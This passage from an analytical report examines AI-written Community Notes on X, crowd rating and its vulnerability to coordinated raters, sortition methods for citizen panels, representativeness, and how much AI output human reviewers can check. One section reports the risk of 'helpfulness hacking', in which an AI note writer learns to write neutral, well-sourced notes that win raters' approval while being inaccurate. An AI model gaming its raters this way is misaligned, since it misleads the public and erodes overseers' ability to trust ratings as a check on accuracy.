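| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

AI notes could get better ratings from every group and still be displayed less often because they arrived later. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write notes at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and having fewer ratings lowers a note's score through the pull towards zero. Among notes written within an hour of each other, Li and Bakker found that nearly equal shares reached helpful status, 21.6% for AI and 22.8% for people.

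The table probably also overstates the AI notes' advantage. About half of the posts with AI notes had no human note, and those posts may have been easier. People also choose which notes to rate, and since X labels AI notes, those who dislike them may skip them. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were identical in 71% of cases, the AI note did better in 15.8%, and the human note did better in 13.2%. That gap is much smaller than the one in the table. The safest reading is that raters found this system's notes about as helpful as human ones, and perhaps slightly better.

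Raters gave the AI more credit for its sources and its neutral language. They were also more likely to call its notes unnecessary (36.6% versus 25.7% of critical ratings on the same posts), often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

### Whether AI notes add to human ones

The number of notes that reached helpful status each day rose by 86.0% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, and September 2026. In June 2026, the Community Writer alone supplied 52% of the notes that reached this status. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people.

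The growth figure does not fully support Miller and colleagues' conclusion that AI notes add to human ones rather than replace them. For every 100 helpful notes a day before the AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still supplied 52% of those, all other writers, human and AI, supplied 89, so people were writing at least a tenth fewer helpful notes than before. This suggests that AI notes partly replaced human ones, although the estimate combines figures from June and September, and the number of human notes may have fallen for other reasons.

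The 42% is also hard to interpret. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI note on those posts and felt no need to write another. Some might have written one if the AI had not done so first, so we cannot tell how many of the posts would otherwise have had no note. X could find out by keeping AI notes off a random sample of posts for a few weeks.

AI writers quickly became major contributors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, November 2025) reported that eight AI accounts contributed about 10% of notes. The news outlet Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. SpaceXAI's writer uses several accounts, so one company now writes most of the notes that X displays. The volunteers can reject any of these notes, but they have lost much of their influence over which posts get notes and what the notes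 contain.

### The demand on raters

AI systems can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. Li and colleagues warned of this in 2025 when they proposed letting AI systems write notes. They suggested that the platform could screen out near-identical notes, direct raters to the posts that matter most, or reuse an approved note when the same claim appears elsewhere.

Ratings are scarce, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than ten, which is effectively too few for display. The Community Writer tries to save volunteers' time by deleting notes that are doing badly. It checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after three ratings if its model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. Its notes made up 41% of all those proposed but received only 22% of ratings, so other writers' notes received about two and a half times as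 many ratings each.

That is a real saving, but it gives the first few raters a lot of influence. Although the deletion model takes account of their viewpoints, three people who happen to be online at the same time may remove a note that thirty others would have supported.

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which ask volunteers to suggest changes to notes as well as rate them. Grok drafts each note and may revise it in response. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. The suggestions improved the notes, with both the final and best versions scoring significantly higher than the first draft. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. This comparison probably understates the success of collaborative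 notes slightly, because each revision counts as a new note and starts again without ratings.

Lack of raters was a large part of the problem. Asking for more effort left X with a smaller and less typical crowd. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median human note had 23. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. Those who took part were mostly veterans, averaging 936 ratings each, and their political views were more polarised than those of other raters.

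None of these studies followed individual volunteers to see whether AI notes make them give up. Miller and colleagues suggest that volunteers may instead stay longer, because people enjoy rating notes that are later published. That is plausible, but people also like to see their own work published. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which having a note published increased the retention of first-time writers by 5%. If AI writers publish notes before newcomers can, fewer newcomers will have a note published.

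### AI-generated images and video

The crowd also labels pictures and videos that other people made with AI. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 82,076 posts that had received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. According to the notes, 7.33% of the posts contained AI-generated material. These posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were significantly more likely to go viral than other misleading posts.

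In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied notes about images and video, including notes that X never displayed. They used keywords and an AI model to sort about 150,000 pairs of notes and posts. The largest category was miscaptioned media, meaning real images or video with a false description.

| | Share of notes on that medium | Median hours to first note | Posts on which a note reached a verdict |
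|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned images | 60.2% | 9.4 | 28.4% |
| AI-generated images | 16.3% | 11.7 | 30.5% |
| Miscaptioned video | 75.6% | 9.1 | 29.5% |
| AI-generated video | 12.8% | 11.3 | 36.2% |

Contributors took about two hours longer to write a first note on AI-generated material, but raters then agreed more often, especially about video. Chrysidis and colleagues also report that 81.4% of notes on AI-generated videos were rated helpful. That figure must cover only notes that received a verdict, since most of the videos had no such note.

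The delay matters because AI-generated posts attract a lot of attention. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of posts as among all posts with images in the collection, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. Half of the reposts that misleading posts in general receive in their first 36 hours come within the first 5.75 hours. If AI-generated images spread at a similar speed, a typical one has done most of its spreading before anyone proposes a note.

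Both studies depend on somebody noticing the fake. An AI-generated video that fooled every contributor would not appear in either collection as AI-generated, so the high agreement on video does not mean the crowd catches most fakes. Chrysidis and colleagues think raters may agree easily because today's fakes still have visible flaws. If so, agreement may fall as the generators improve. Over the period they studied, automatic detectors became steadily worse at telling AI-generated images from real ones.

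Contributors increasingly rely on AI for evidence too. Many notes on AI-generated images link to a conversation with Grok or ChatGPT. Raters may accept this as evidence even though a chatbot can be wrong about where a picture came from. Li and Bakker's AI writer, which had no tool for finding earlier copies of an image, had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content. The Community Writer has a stricter check that requires the source to contain exactly the same picture if the note says the picture is old or out of context.

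### Notes that come late or never appear

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimates that reposts fall by 62% on average once a note appears. But only 13.5% of helpful notes appeared within the first 5.75 hours, so notes prevented just 15.3% of reposts over a post's whole life. Users also deleted 15.8% of posts whose note scored just above the 0.4 display threshold, compared with 8.6% of those whose note scored just below it. The notes on either side of the threshold were probably of similar quality, so displaying them seems to have caused the additional deletions.

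Estimates of the delay vary widely. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* reports a median of 14.3 hours between a post and its displayed note, while Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report an average of 65.7 hours. A few notes on posts that are already days old can raise an average considerably, so the median better reflects the typical case. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until someone writes the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reach a verdict.

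AI writers can shorten the time before a note is written. Half of the posts in the largest feed are about three hours old or less, and the Community Writer was first with a note on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer. Approving the note still depends on human raters. If they take seven hours to approve a note written three hours after the post, the note appears ten hours after the post, well past the busiest period.

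Most notes never appear. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 11.5% of 1.8 million notes reached agreement on publication, and *Beyond the Crowd* found that 87.9% of health notes never left "needs more ratings". Many of these notes were probably rightly left unpublished, since some were duplicates and others argued that the post needed no note. But good notes also go unpublished, mostly on divisive subjects. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which reported that X never displayed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US election. The bridging rule makes this hard to avoid, because the algorithm can't distinguish a true note that one side rejects from a partisan one.

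Even a note that is never published can do harm. In October 2025 someone proposed a note saying that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. CJR reports that the note was wrong and that X never displayed it publicly. But contributors could see it, and screenshots spread widely enough for Senator Ted Cruz to base a since-deleted post on the claim.

### Self-selected raters and coordinated rating

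Raters volunteer rather than being drawn by lot, and they choose what to rate. The most active 10% of writers produce 58% of notes. The bridging algorithm corrects for one side having more raters than the other, as in the example of note A, but it cannot add the views of people who do not take part, including everyone who does not use X.

Coordinated groups could also exploit the algorithm. In the example above, note B had a score of 0.45 with 40 raters on each side. Suppose seven more accounts, all with a record of left-leaning ratings, mark it unhelpful. Support on the left falls from 75% to 64%, the score drops to 0.39, and X does not display the note. Getting note A displayed would take 11 such accounts, all rating it helpful. In both cases, the group would first need to spend time rating like ordinary left-leaning contributors, because the algorithm would discount accounts that always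 give the same rating.

This example leaves out X's other defences, but the algorithm showed a similar weakness in simulations. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study by Truong and colleagues that ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 artificial datasets and found that a small fraction of biased or careless raters was enough to keep helpful notes from appearing. The simulations cannot show how often anyone exploits this weakness.

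Li and colleagues, three of whom worked at X, reply that a platform can check that each account belongs to a different person, limit any one account's influence, and detect groups that act together. They say Community Notes systems already use such measures. Requiring a verified phone number makes fake accounts harder to create, but does not stop real people from agreeing in a group chat to vote down a note.

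### Writers that learn to please raters

An AI writer that learns from ratings will get better at whatever raters reward. Li and colleagues warn that a model may learn to write neutral, well-sourced notes that persuade people on both sides but are not accurate, a danger they call "helpfulness hacking." For example, a note about a drug might link to a genuine study that does not support the note's claim. If few raters open the link, both sides may approve the note. The bridging algorithm would not help, because it filters out only the errors that divide raters.

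The Community Writer uses ratings at several stages. SpaceXAI trained its main writing model on what people had found helpful. A second model predicts whether raters will approve each draft, and a third compares the draft with the 100 latest successes and the 100 latest failures. Other parts of the system examine the sources, but Miller and colleagues judge the results by ratings, speed and views, and do not report how many of the notes were true. They cite a 2024 study in which 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it was published before AI writers joined. Having experts check a random sample of displayed AI notes would show whether ratings are becoming a less reliable guide to accuracy.

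Li and colleagues propose to help raters by having one AI argue against a note and another argue for it, so that the rater can judge between them. They also worry that AI writers will converge on one bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding original notes. They expect competition from human writers to help with both problems, but that depends on people continuing to write notes, which is less certain now that AI writers supply more than half of the helpful ones.

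### What this crowd cannot reach

Community Notes works on material that everyone can see, so volunteers in different countries can check the same post and source and rate the same note. But when a chatbot tells a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, only the tenant and the company that runs the chatbot have the text. No other user can request a note on it, and there is no public page to display one. Volunteers can see the mistake only if the tenant posts a screenshot, which may happen after the deadline has passed.

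If raters approve a note saying that a video of a flood is AI-generated, the video stays online and the program that produced it works as before. The raters' decision binds X only on whether the note appears, and X can change the algorithm and threshold used to decide that.

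## Who takes part and how representative they must be

The raters on Community Notes volunteer. A survey company supplied the Americans who voted on Anthropic's public constitution, and OpenAI's study of its Model Spec was open only to people who could read English. Organisers often call such groups representative, but the word has at least four meanings, and a group can be representative in one sense but not another.

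### Four meanings of "representative"

Suppose the town council wants residents to oversee its chatbot. The group could resemble the town in age, sex, income and education (demographic likeness). It could include at least one person who holds each of the main views about what the chatbot should do. The people most affected, such as tenants who rely on the chatbot for eviction deadlines, could make up a far larger share of the group than of the town. Finally, residents could authorise the group to speak for them, perhaps by electing it.

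A panel that matches the town on every census category may not include a single tenant facing eviction. Forty such tenants would know a lot about the chatbot's mistakes, but nobody has asked them to decide how it should talk to the other residents. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) list similar tests from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin: whether people accept their representatives, whether the representatives resemble them, and whether the representatives advance their interests. People may be more likely to accept a group they elected, while a group chosen by lottery may resemble them more closely. Wielinga and Buijsman do not resolve this dilemma, which they regard as a problem for every system short of direct democracy.

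The kind of representation a group needs depends on its task.

| Task | What the group needs most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting default behaviour for all users | Demographic likeness | The result stands in for what the whole population would choose |
| Listing problems and possible rules | Range of opinion, and people affected | One person can raise a point that everyone else missed |
| Judging whether an output demeans a particular group | Members of that group | Other people may not notice the insult |
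| Checking facts | Accuracy, and errors that differ between members | A wrong deadline is wrong whoever reads it |
| Making a decision that others must obey | Authorisation, as well as the above | The losing side needs a reason to accept the result |

Authorisation is the hardest to supply. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", randomly selected panels that would decide on behalf of everyone affected whether, and on what conditions, a company may use their data, for instance to train a generative model. The proposal is speculative design and has not been tried, but it addresses a real difficulty, since a company often cannot ask each person individually. Still, a novelist whose books are in the training data could reasonably object that she never agreed to let a panel consent for her, however closely its members resembled the population.

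### How a lottery selects a panel

In an ideal lottery, a panel of k people from a population of n gives each person a chance of k/n, and a group that makes up 10% of the population gets 10% of the seats on average. Real lotteries fall short of this because most people decline. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, report that typically only 2 to 5% of those contacted are willing to serve. Organisers therefore work in stages:

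1. They fix the size of the panel and set quotas, for example that a panel of 40 must include between 19 and 21 women.
2. They send thousands of invitations to people picked at random.
3. Recipients who are willing to serve join a pool and give their age, gender, education and so on.
4. A selection algorithm draws a panel from the pool that meets every quota.

Inviting people to a citizens' assembly can be complicated even where population registers exist. In Germany, municipalities hold the registers, so organisers have to decide how many invitation letters to send to each town. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers two algorithms for this and tests them on data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. No register of chatbot users exists, and people affected by a chatbot they don't use are even harder to find.

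Volunteer bias arises at the third stage. Suppose organisers send 10,000 letters, half of them to graduates. If 4% of the graduates and 2% of the non-graduates volunteer, the pool contains 200 graduates and 100 non-graduates. A simple random draw of 30 people from this pool would select about 20 graduates and 10 non-graduates, although the two groups are equally large in the population.

The 2020 paper corrects this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to volunteer. If qᵢ is the probability that person i joins the pool when invited, the chance of moving from the pool to the panel is

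πᵢ = k × (1/qᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (1/qⱼ), where the sum covers everyone in the pool.

In the example, the sum is 200 × 25 + 100 × 50 = 10,000. Each graduate in the pool has a 7.5% chance of a seat and each non-graduate 15%, so the panel has about 15 of each. Everyone who receives a letter has the same 0.3% overall chance of a seat (4% × 7.5% for graduates and 2% × 15% for non-graduates).

Organisers never observe qᵢ, because they collect no data on people who ignore the letter. Flanigan and her co-authors estimated it by comparing the pool with a public survey of the general population. The estimate can correct only for characteristics recorded in both, which usually don't include attitudes to AI. In a survey of the American public by Anthropic (2026), 64% worried about AI displacing jobs. If 2% of worried people volunteered and 4% of everyone else did, worried people would make up only 47% of the pool.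 A panel drawn from that pool could meet every quota for age, gender and education without anyone noticing that worried people were underrepresented.

The bias could also go in the opposite direction, since people who fear for their jobs have a good reason to take part. But Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, report that when OpenAI reviewed its ten grant projects, it thought people anxious about AI were perhaps less willing to take part. An organiser can guard against both possibilities by asking volunteers a question about AI from a good national survey and setting a quota on the answers.

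### Fair chances for volunteers

Quotas create a second problem by making some volunteers much easier to fit into a valid panel than others. For example, suppose a panel of two must contain exactly one woman and exactly one graduate. The pool has six people: three women with degrees, one woman without a degree, one man with a degree and one man without. Only four panels are valid. The man without a degree can be paired with any of the three women graduates, or the woman without a degree can be paired with the man who has one.

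The quotas make it impossible to give everyone an equal 33% chance. A simple method picks the first member at random and then finds a partner who fits the quotas, which gives each woman graduate a 22% chance. The fairest lottery gives each of the four possible panels a 25% chance, which raises the lowest individual chance from 22% to 25%. The man without a degree then has a 75% chance, because he is the only possible partner for three of the others.

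Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, apply this reasoning to real pools. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest of anyone's chances of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few, calculates the fairest lottery over them, and adds whichever new panel would improve fairness most. When no addition helps, it uses the lottery to draw one panel.

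"Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies" compared LEXIMIN with an earlier algorithm, LEGACY, on ten real pools. LEGACY, which the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of assemblies, had used before, fills seats one at a time and tries only to avoid breaking a quota. These are four of the ten pools.

| Pool | Panel | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance under LEGACY | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
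|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

Across the ten pools, a median of 46% of volunteers were less likely to be selected under LEGACY than the least likely volunteer was under LEXIMIN. The people LEGACY almost never chose tended to have several characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool. For example, if graduates, older people and city dwellers all volunteered readily, LEGACY would be unlikely to choose an older graduate from the city.

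Flanigan and colleagues show that these people's greater likelihood of volunteering cannot make up for their lower chance of selection. The lowest chance was typically less than a hundredth of the average, so they would have to volunteer more than a hundred times as often as average, which is impossible when the average response rate is 2 to 5%.

LEXIMIN also made a public draw possible. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned its output into 1,000 numbered panels and drew three digits from lottery machines to choose one. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels they were on. A company convening a panel on its own model could use the same procedure to show that it had not picked the members itself.

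The algorithm controls each person's chance of selection but not who serves together. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that the algorithm chooses among only a few panels, so some pairs of volunteers may always or never serve together. Suppose two blind volunteers each have a 10% chance of selection. The chance that the assembly has no blind member is 90% if they always serve together and 80% if they never do.

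Their alternative, MAXENTROPY, gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of selection. This is equivalent to drawing people at random and redrawing until a panel meets the quotas, which is easy to explain to a politician, though the actual program needs elaborate shortcuts. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. When the researchers removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, MAXENTROPY's panels were more likely than LEXIMIN's type of panel to meet them by luck. This is useful for groups that organisers didn't think to protect. Individuals' chances of selection are less equal under MAXENTROPY, but a second version starts with fair individual chances and randomises the panels as much as possible while preserving them.

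### Small groups inside large samples

A survey needs less from each participant than a panel does, so it can be much larger. For a random sample of n people, the margin of error at 95% confidence on a percentage p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 people and p near one half, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A minority that makes up 5% of the population would have about 50 members in the sample, and the margin for them would be about 14 points. If 60% of those 50 approve a rule, the true figure for the minority could plausibly be between 46% and 74%, so we can't tell whether most of them support it.

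Random sampling alone would require about 21,000 people to reduce the minority's margin of error to 3 points. Deliberately recruiting more of the minority, then reducing their weight in the overall result, requires fewer people. With 500 people from the minority and 500 from everyone else, the minority's margin falls to 4.4 points, while the overall margin rises from 3.1 to 4.2.

Anthropic's survey shows this loss of precision on a large scale. It covered 51,993 Americans, with a target of about 1,000 in most states, so small states had far more than their share of respondents. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The reported margin is 0.6, which corresponds to a simple random sample of about 27,000. The design let the company report results for individual states, though the margin for Wyoming was still 9.1 points. All these margins cover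 only random sampling error. They don't measure how the respondents, who were volunteers from YouGov's online panel, differ from people who would never join.

Citizens' panels are too small for percentages of this kind, and they can miss a small group altogether. If 1% of the population uses a screen reader, a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including no screen-reader users. The panel would need 299 members to reduce that chance to 5%. A quota can guarantee the group a seat, but a single member then has to represent everyone in it. That member may be enough to point out that a chatbot's answers are unreadable when formatted as tables, but has only one of the panel's 100 votes.

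### How raters' backgrounds change their judgements

Representation matters in rating single outputs partly because people judge them differently. For years, developers' datasets usually merged the ratings for each item into one label, which hid any disagreement. Google's DICES dataset (2023) instead kept the separate safety ratings that people of different backgrounds gave to the same chatbot conversations. PRISM (2024) linked the backgrounds of 1,500 people in 75 countries to their preferences in live conversations with 21 language models.

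Later work found differences between demographic groups that could change whether an image is judged safe. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings of images from text-to-image models and simulated a typical safety review, in which three to five people rate each image and their average rating determines the verdict. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everybody else. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged bias in 24 to 28 images that other groups had marked safe. Generation Z raters also flagged more bias than Millennials or Generation X.

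*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a study by Ali and colleagues in which men rated the same text responses as less toxic than women did. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in them than liberal and White participants did, respectively. The paper argues that such disagreement often carries information about who is exposed to a harm, and that a majority vote can erase it.

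A majority vote among randomly chosen raters can override a small group's judgment. Suppose that 80% of a group finds an image demeaning, along with 10% of everyone else, and that the group makes up 10% of the raters. Overall, 17% of raters would flag the image. A majority of five random raters would flag it only about 4% of the time, and 59% of such panels would include nobody from the group. A majority of five raters from the group itself would flag it 94% of the time. Hiring more raters at random makes things worse for the group, because the majority becomes even more likely to rate the image safe.

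Whether the majority is wrong depends on why the raters disagree. If the image contains a slur that only the group recognises, a short explanation might change the other raters' minds. If everyone recognises the insult but people differ on how much of it to tolerate, an explanation won't settle the disagreement. Averaging the ratings hides both kinds of disagreement, so a developer should at least look at the ratings by group before merging them.

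A stricter rule would hold back any image that most raters in any one group flag. With ten groups of five raters, and each rater wrongly flagging 10% of harmless images, this rule would stop about 8% of harmless images and need 50 ratings per image instead of five. Demographic labels are also a crude guide to how a person will judge an image. In the example above, one in five members of the group sees nothing wrong with the image, so a reviewer who sends every doubtful image to a single Black colleague has a fair chance of getting an untypical answer.

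### People the organisers left out

Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution screened out people who had not heard of generative AI, and it could not balance its sample by race. The screening makes practical sense because people who have never heard of a chatbot may find it hard to propose rules for one, but they can still receive a letter that a chatbot drafted or lose work to one. According to *Conditional Values* (2026), the latest round of the World Values Survey includes "not heard of AI" as a possible answer when asking whether AI is good or bad for humanity, so researchers can count these people.

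People who don't use AI hold different views from users on some questions. In Anthropic's later survey, which included non-users, 70% of people who never use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. Worry about becoming mentally dependent on AI was 62% among people who never use it at work and 46% among daily users. The heaviest users, about 6% of the population, were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in regulating AI, about the same as the 71% of all Americans. Leaving out non-users would therefore distort a consultation on how fast to proceed, but would probably matter much less for one on whether to regulate. These figures are only a rough guide to the views that Anthropic's screening excluded, because a person can know about generative AI without using it.

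The lack of racial balance among Anthropic's participants is harder to assess. In the rating studies, judgements of both images and text differed by race, but Anthropic's participants voted only on general principles, not on particular answers. People of different races may agree to rule out racist answers and still disagree about which answers are racist.

OpenAI's study covered 19 countries, but its English requirement limited whom it reached. In Brazil or Japan, adults who can comfortably compare four long answers in English are likely to be better educated than most people there and more used to American media, so including them does little to represent those countries' populations. This matters more because the answers concerned political speech and sexual content, on which views probably differ widely between countries. Translation would have cost money and introduced errors, but Meta's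 multilingual forum in 2023 showed that it is feasible.

### Samples of the world

The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the constitution experiment, runs a repeated international survey on AI called Global Dialogues. Each of its first seven waves reached between 971 and 1,280 people in roughly 50 to 70 countries. Organisers recruit participants online through purposive sampling, which means they look for particular kinds of people instead of drawing names at random.

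*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) measures how closely these samples match the world's population. If sᵢ is a category's share of the sample and pᵢ its share of the population, the index is

1 − ½ Σ |sᵢ − pᵢ|.

A score of 1 means the sample matches the population perfectly. If women were 60% of a sample and 50% of the population, the score for gender would be 0.9, because a tenth of the sample would have to change category to match the population. Global Dialogues scores above 0.97 on gender and about 0.83 on continent. When the categories combine country, gender and age (Kenyan women in their thirties, for example), it averages only 0.34, which means about two thirds of the sample would have to change category.

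The low score is partly unavoidable, since a thousand people cannot fill more than a thousand categories in the right proportions, even with a perfect lottery. But it still points to limits on what the survey can support. One wave had 1,050 participants from 57 countries, or about 18 per country. Even if those 18 were a random sample, the margin of error for a country would be about 23 percentage points, so Global Dialogues cannot show what people in a single country, such as Peru, think. It can show that a worry is common on several continents, and repeating it can reveal changes over time.

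The World Values Survey takes larger samples from fewer countries. *Conditional Values* uses 40,960 responses from 24 countries, about 1,700 each, and does not treat them as a sample of the world. The 24 do not include India or China, where about a third of humanity lives. The paper's main models give every country the same total weight, so Andorra, with some 80,000 people, counts as much as Indonesia, with about 280 million. This is sensible for studying how attitudes vary between countries, but using the same weights to set global rules for a chatbot would give each Andorran several thousand times the influence of each Indonesian. Weighting by population would let a few large countries outvote the rest. Organisers of a global vote have to choose whether to give people or countries equal weight, and defend that choice, because no sampling method can settle it.

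### The case for smaller groups

Moats and Ganguly think the search for a representative sample is partly a mistake. They read the reports of OpenAI's ten grant teams and heard from six by interview or email. They found that most projects shared assumptions that came largely from OpenAI's grant call: participation must scale and concerns a single general model, one procedure suits everybody, the aim is to extract abstract principles, people should reach consensus on them, and the participants should be statistically representative.

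They contrast this with representation in the political sense, which can mean deliberately including people the technology industry has overlooked. One grant team, Inclusive AI, worked only with disabled people in the United States and people from the Global South. Another, Ubuntu-AI, worked with African artists to build an image generator designed to trace each picture to the artists whose work it drew on and pay them. A random sample of the world would have included almost no African artists, and those few would have answered other people's questions about a chatbot.

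Moats and Ganguly also ran a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quizzes. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples and asked whether a sentence about a fox was a problem. The teachers said it wasn't, but they worried that if ChatGPT produced similar quizzes across the country, pupils would learn to predict the questions. Neither researcher had thought of this, and a vote on whether AI should be "respectful" probably would not have revealed it.

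This was one informal session with teachers whom the researchers found through personal contacts. It shows that a small group can discover an unexpected problem, but not how many teachers share the worry or whether pupils could predict the questions. Finding that out would require a larger and more carefully chosen sample. The two methods therefore suit different stages of the same work. Moats and Ganguly suggest that online voting could follow practical exercises within a community, with participants voting on problems and experiences instead of principles.

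Their approach fits a specialised tool better than a general one. Teachers can reasonably govern a quiz generator that only they use. But ChatGPT's default rules apply to teachers, pupils, tenants and novelists, and if local groups want different defaults, someone has to choose between them or let each group have its own. Ron Eglash of the Ubuntu-AI team proposes a "fractal" structure, in which local discussions feed into more central ones. Participants in the central discussions would still need a way to decide how much weight each local group should get, a question of representation that the local groups had avoided.

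Moats and Ganguly's most serious complaint is that a process without binding results is "market research", an argument they cite from Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX. This complaint applies however large or representative the group is.

### The objection to "democratising" AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the call for wider participation altogether. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions anywhere from design to deployment. He makes five objections:

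- AI does not create a special demand for legitimacy that participation would meet.
- Wider participation duplicates existing institutions, such as legislatures and regulators.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
- The public has moral blind spots, so participation creates problems of its own.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it, such as discriminatory algorithms.

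He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

Wielinga and Buijsman quote Himmelreich's objection that the most marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part. Volunteer bias supports him, since even random invitations produce an unrepresentative pool of volunteers. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that organisers can pay participants, and that they should ask affected people to govern a system more than to help design it, because design takes more work and mostly benefits the system's owner. They accept that some people will still be unable to take part, including many who are too ill to work and depend on benefits that an algorithm may decide. Officials would have to learn about their needs in other ways.

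Wielinga and Buijsman answer the duplication objection by arguing that laws leave many important choices open. For example, a parliament that requires AI systems to watermark their output has not decided whether companies may replace their translators with those systems. This is a good reply to the claim that existing law is enough. It is weaker against Himmelreich's proposal for a more democratic regulator, which could make many of those choices without a new citizens' body.

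Wielinga and Buijsman mainly argue that people deserve a say in decisions that govern their lives, even when the outcome would be no better. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups could discuss and change how an algorithm had divided goods among them. People rated the process as fairer when they had this power, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. One explanation is that people value being heard. Another, which Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, is that participants tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's division was already the best. The result also suggests that participation can make people more content without altering the decision, which should worry anyone who suspects companies of consulting for show. Those groups had the power to change the decision, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's participants.

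Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they concede that it may have real drawbacks.

American opinion partly supports each side. In Anthropic's survey, a large majority favoured government involvement, which fits Himmelreich's preference for public institutions over new forms of participation. But only 20% of respondents trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, barely more than the 15% who trusted AI companies. Respondents placed the most trust in independent experts (43%), who are neither elected nor chosen by lot.

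## How much output people can review

The members of a group can read only so much, however carefully an organiser chooses them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* reports that users were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* dates the figure to mid-2025 and puts it at about 29,000 a second. Today's number is probably higher, since OpenAI has found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started.

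Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to read and judge an answer, which is quick if they have to look up a fact. Reviewing one day's answers once would take 2.5 billion minutes, or about 42 million hours. That is an eight-hour day for 5.2 million people.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of all outputs that human reviewers examine. If R reviewers each make j judgements a day, each output needs k judgements, and the system produces N outputs a day, then

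coverage = (R × j) ÷ (k × N).

If 1,000 reviewers each judge 100 outputs a day, they make 100,000 judgements. With five judgements per output, they cover 20,000 outputs. For a system that produces one billion outputs a day, that is one in 50,000. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, it would be one in 125,000. Covering 1% of a billion daily outputs would take 500,000 reviewers.

Small systems are much easier to review. If the town council's chatbot gives 400 answers a day, 20 residents working at the same rate could read every answer five times.

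### When output outgrows its reviewers

Software companies already have this problem, because programmers with AI tools write code faster than their colleagues can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025: to use AI to double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

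| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

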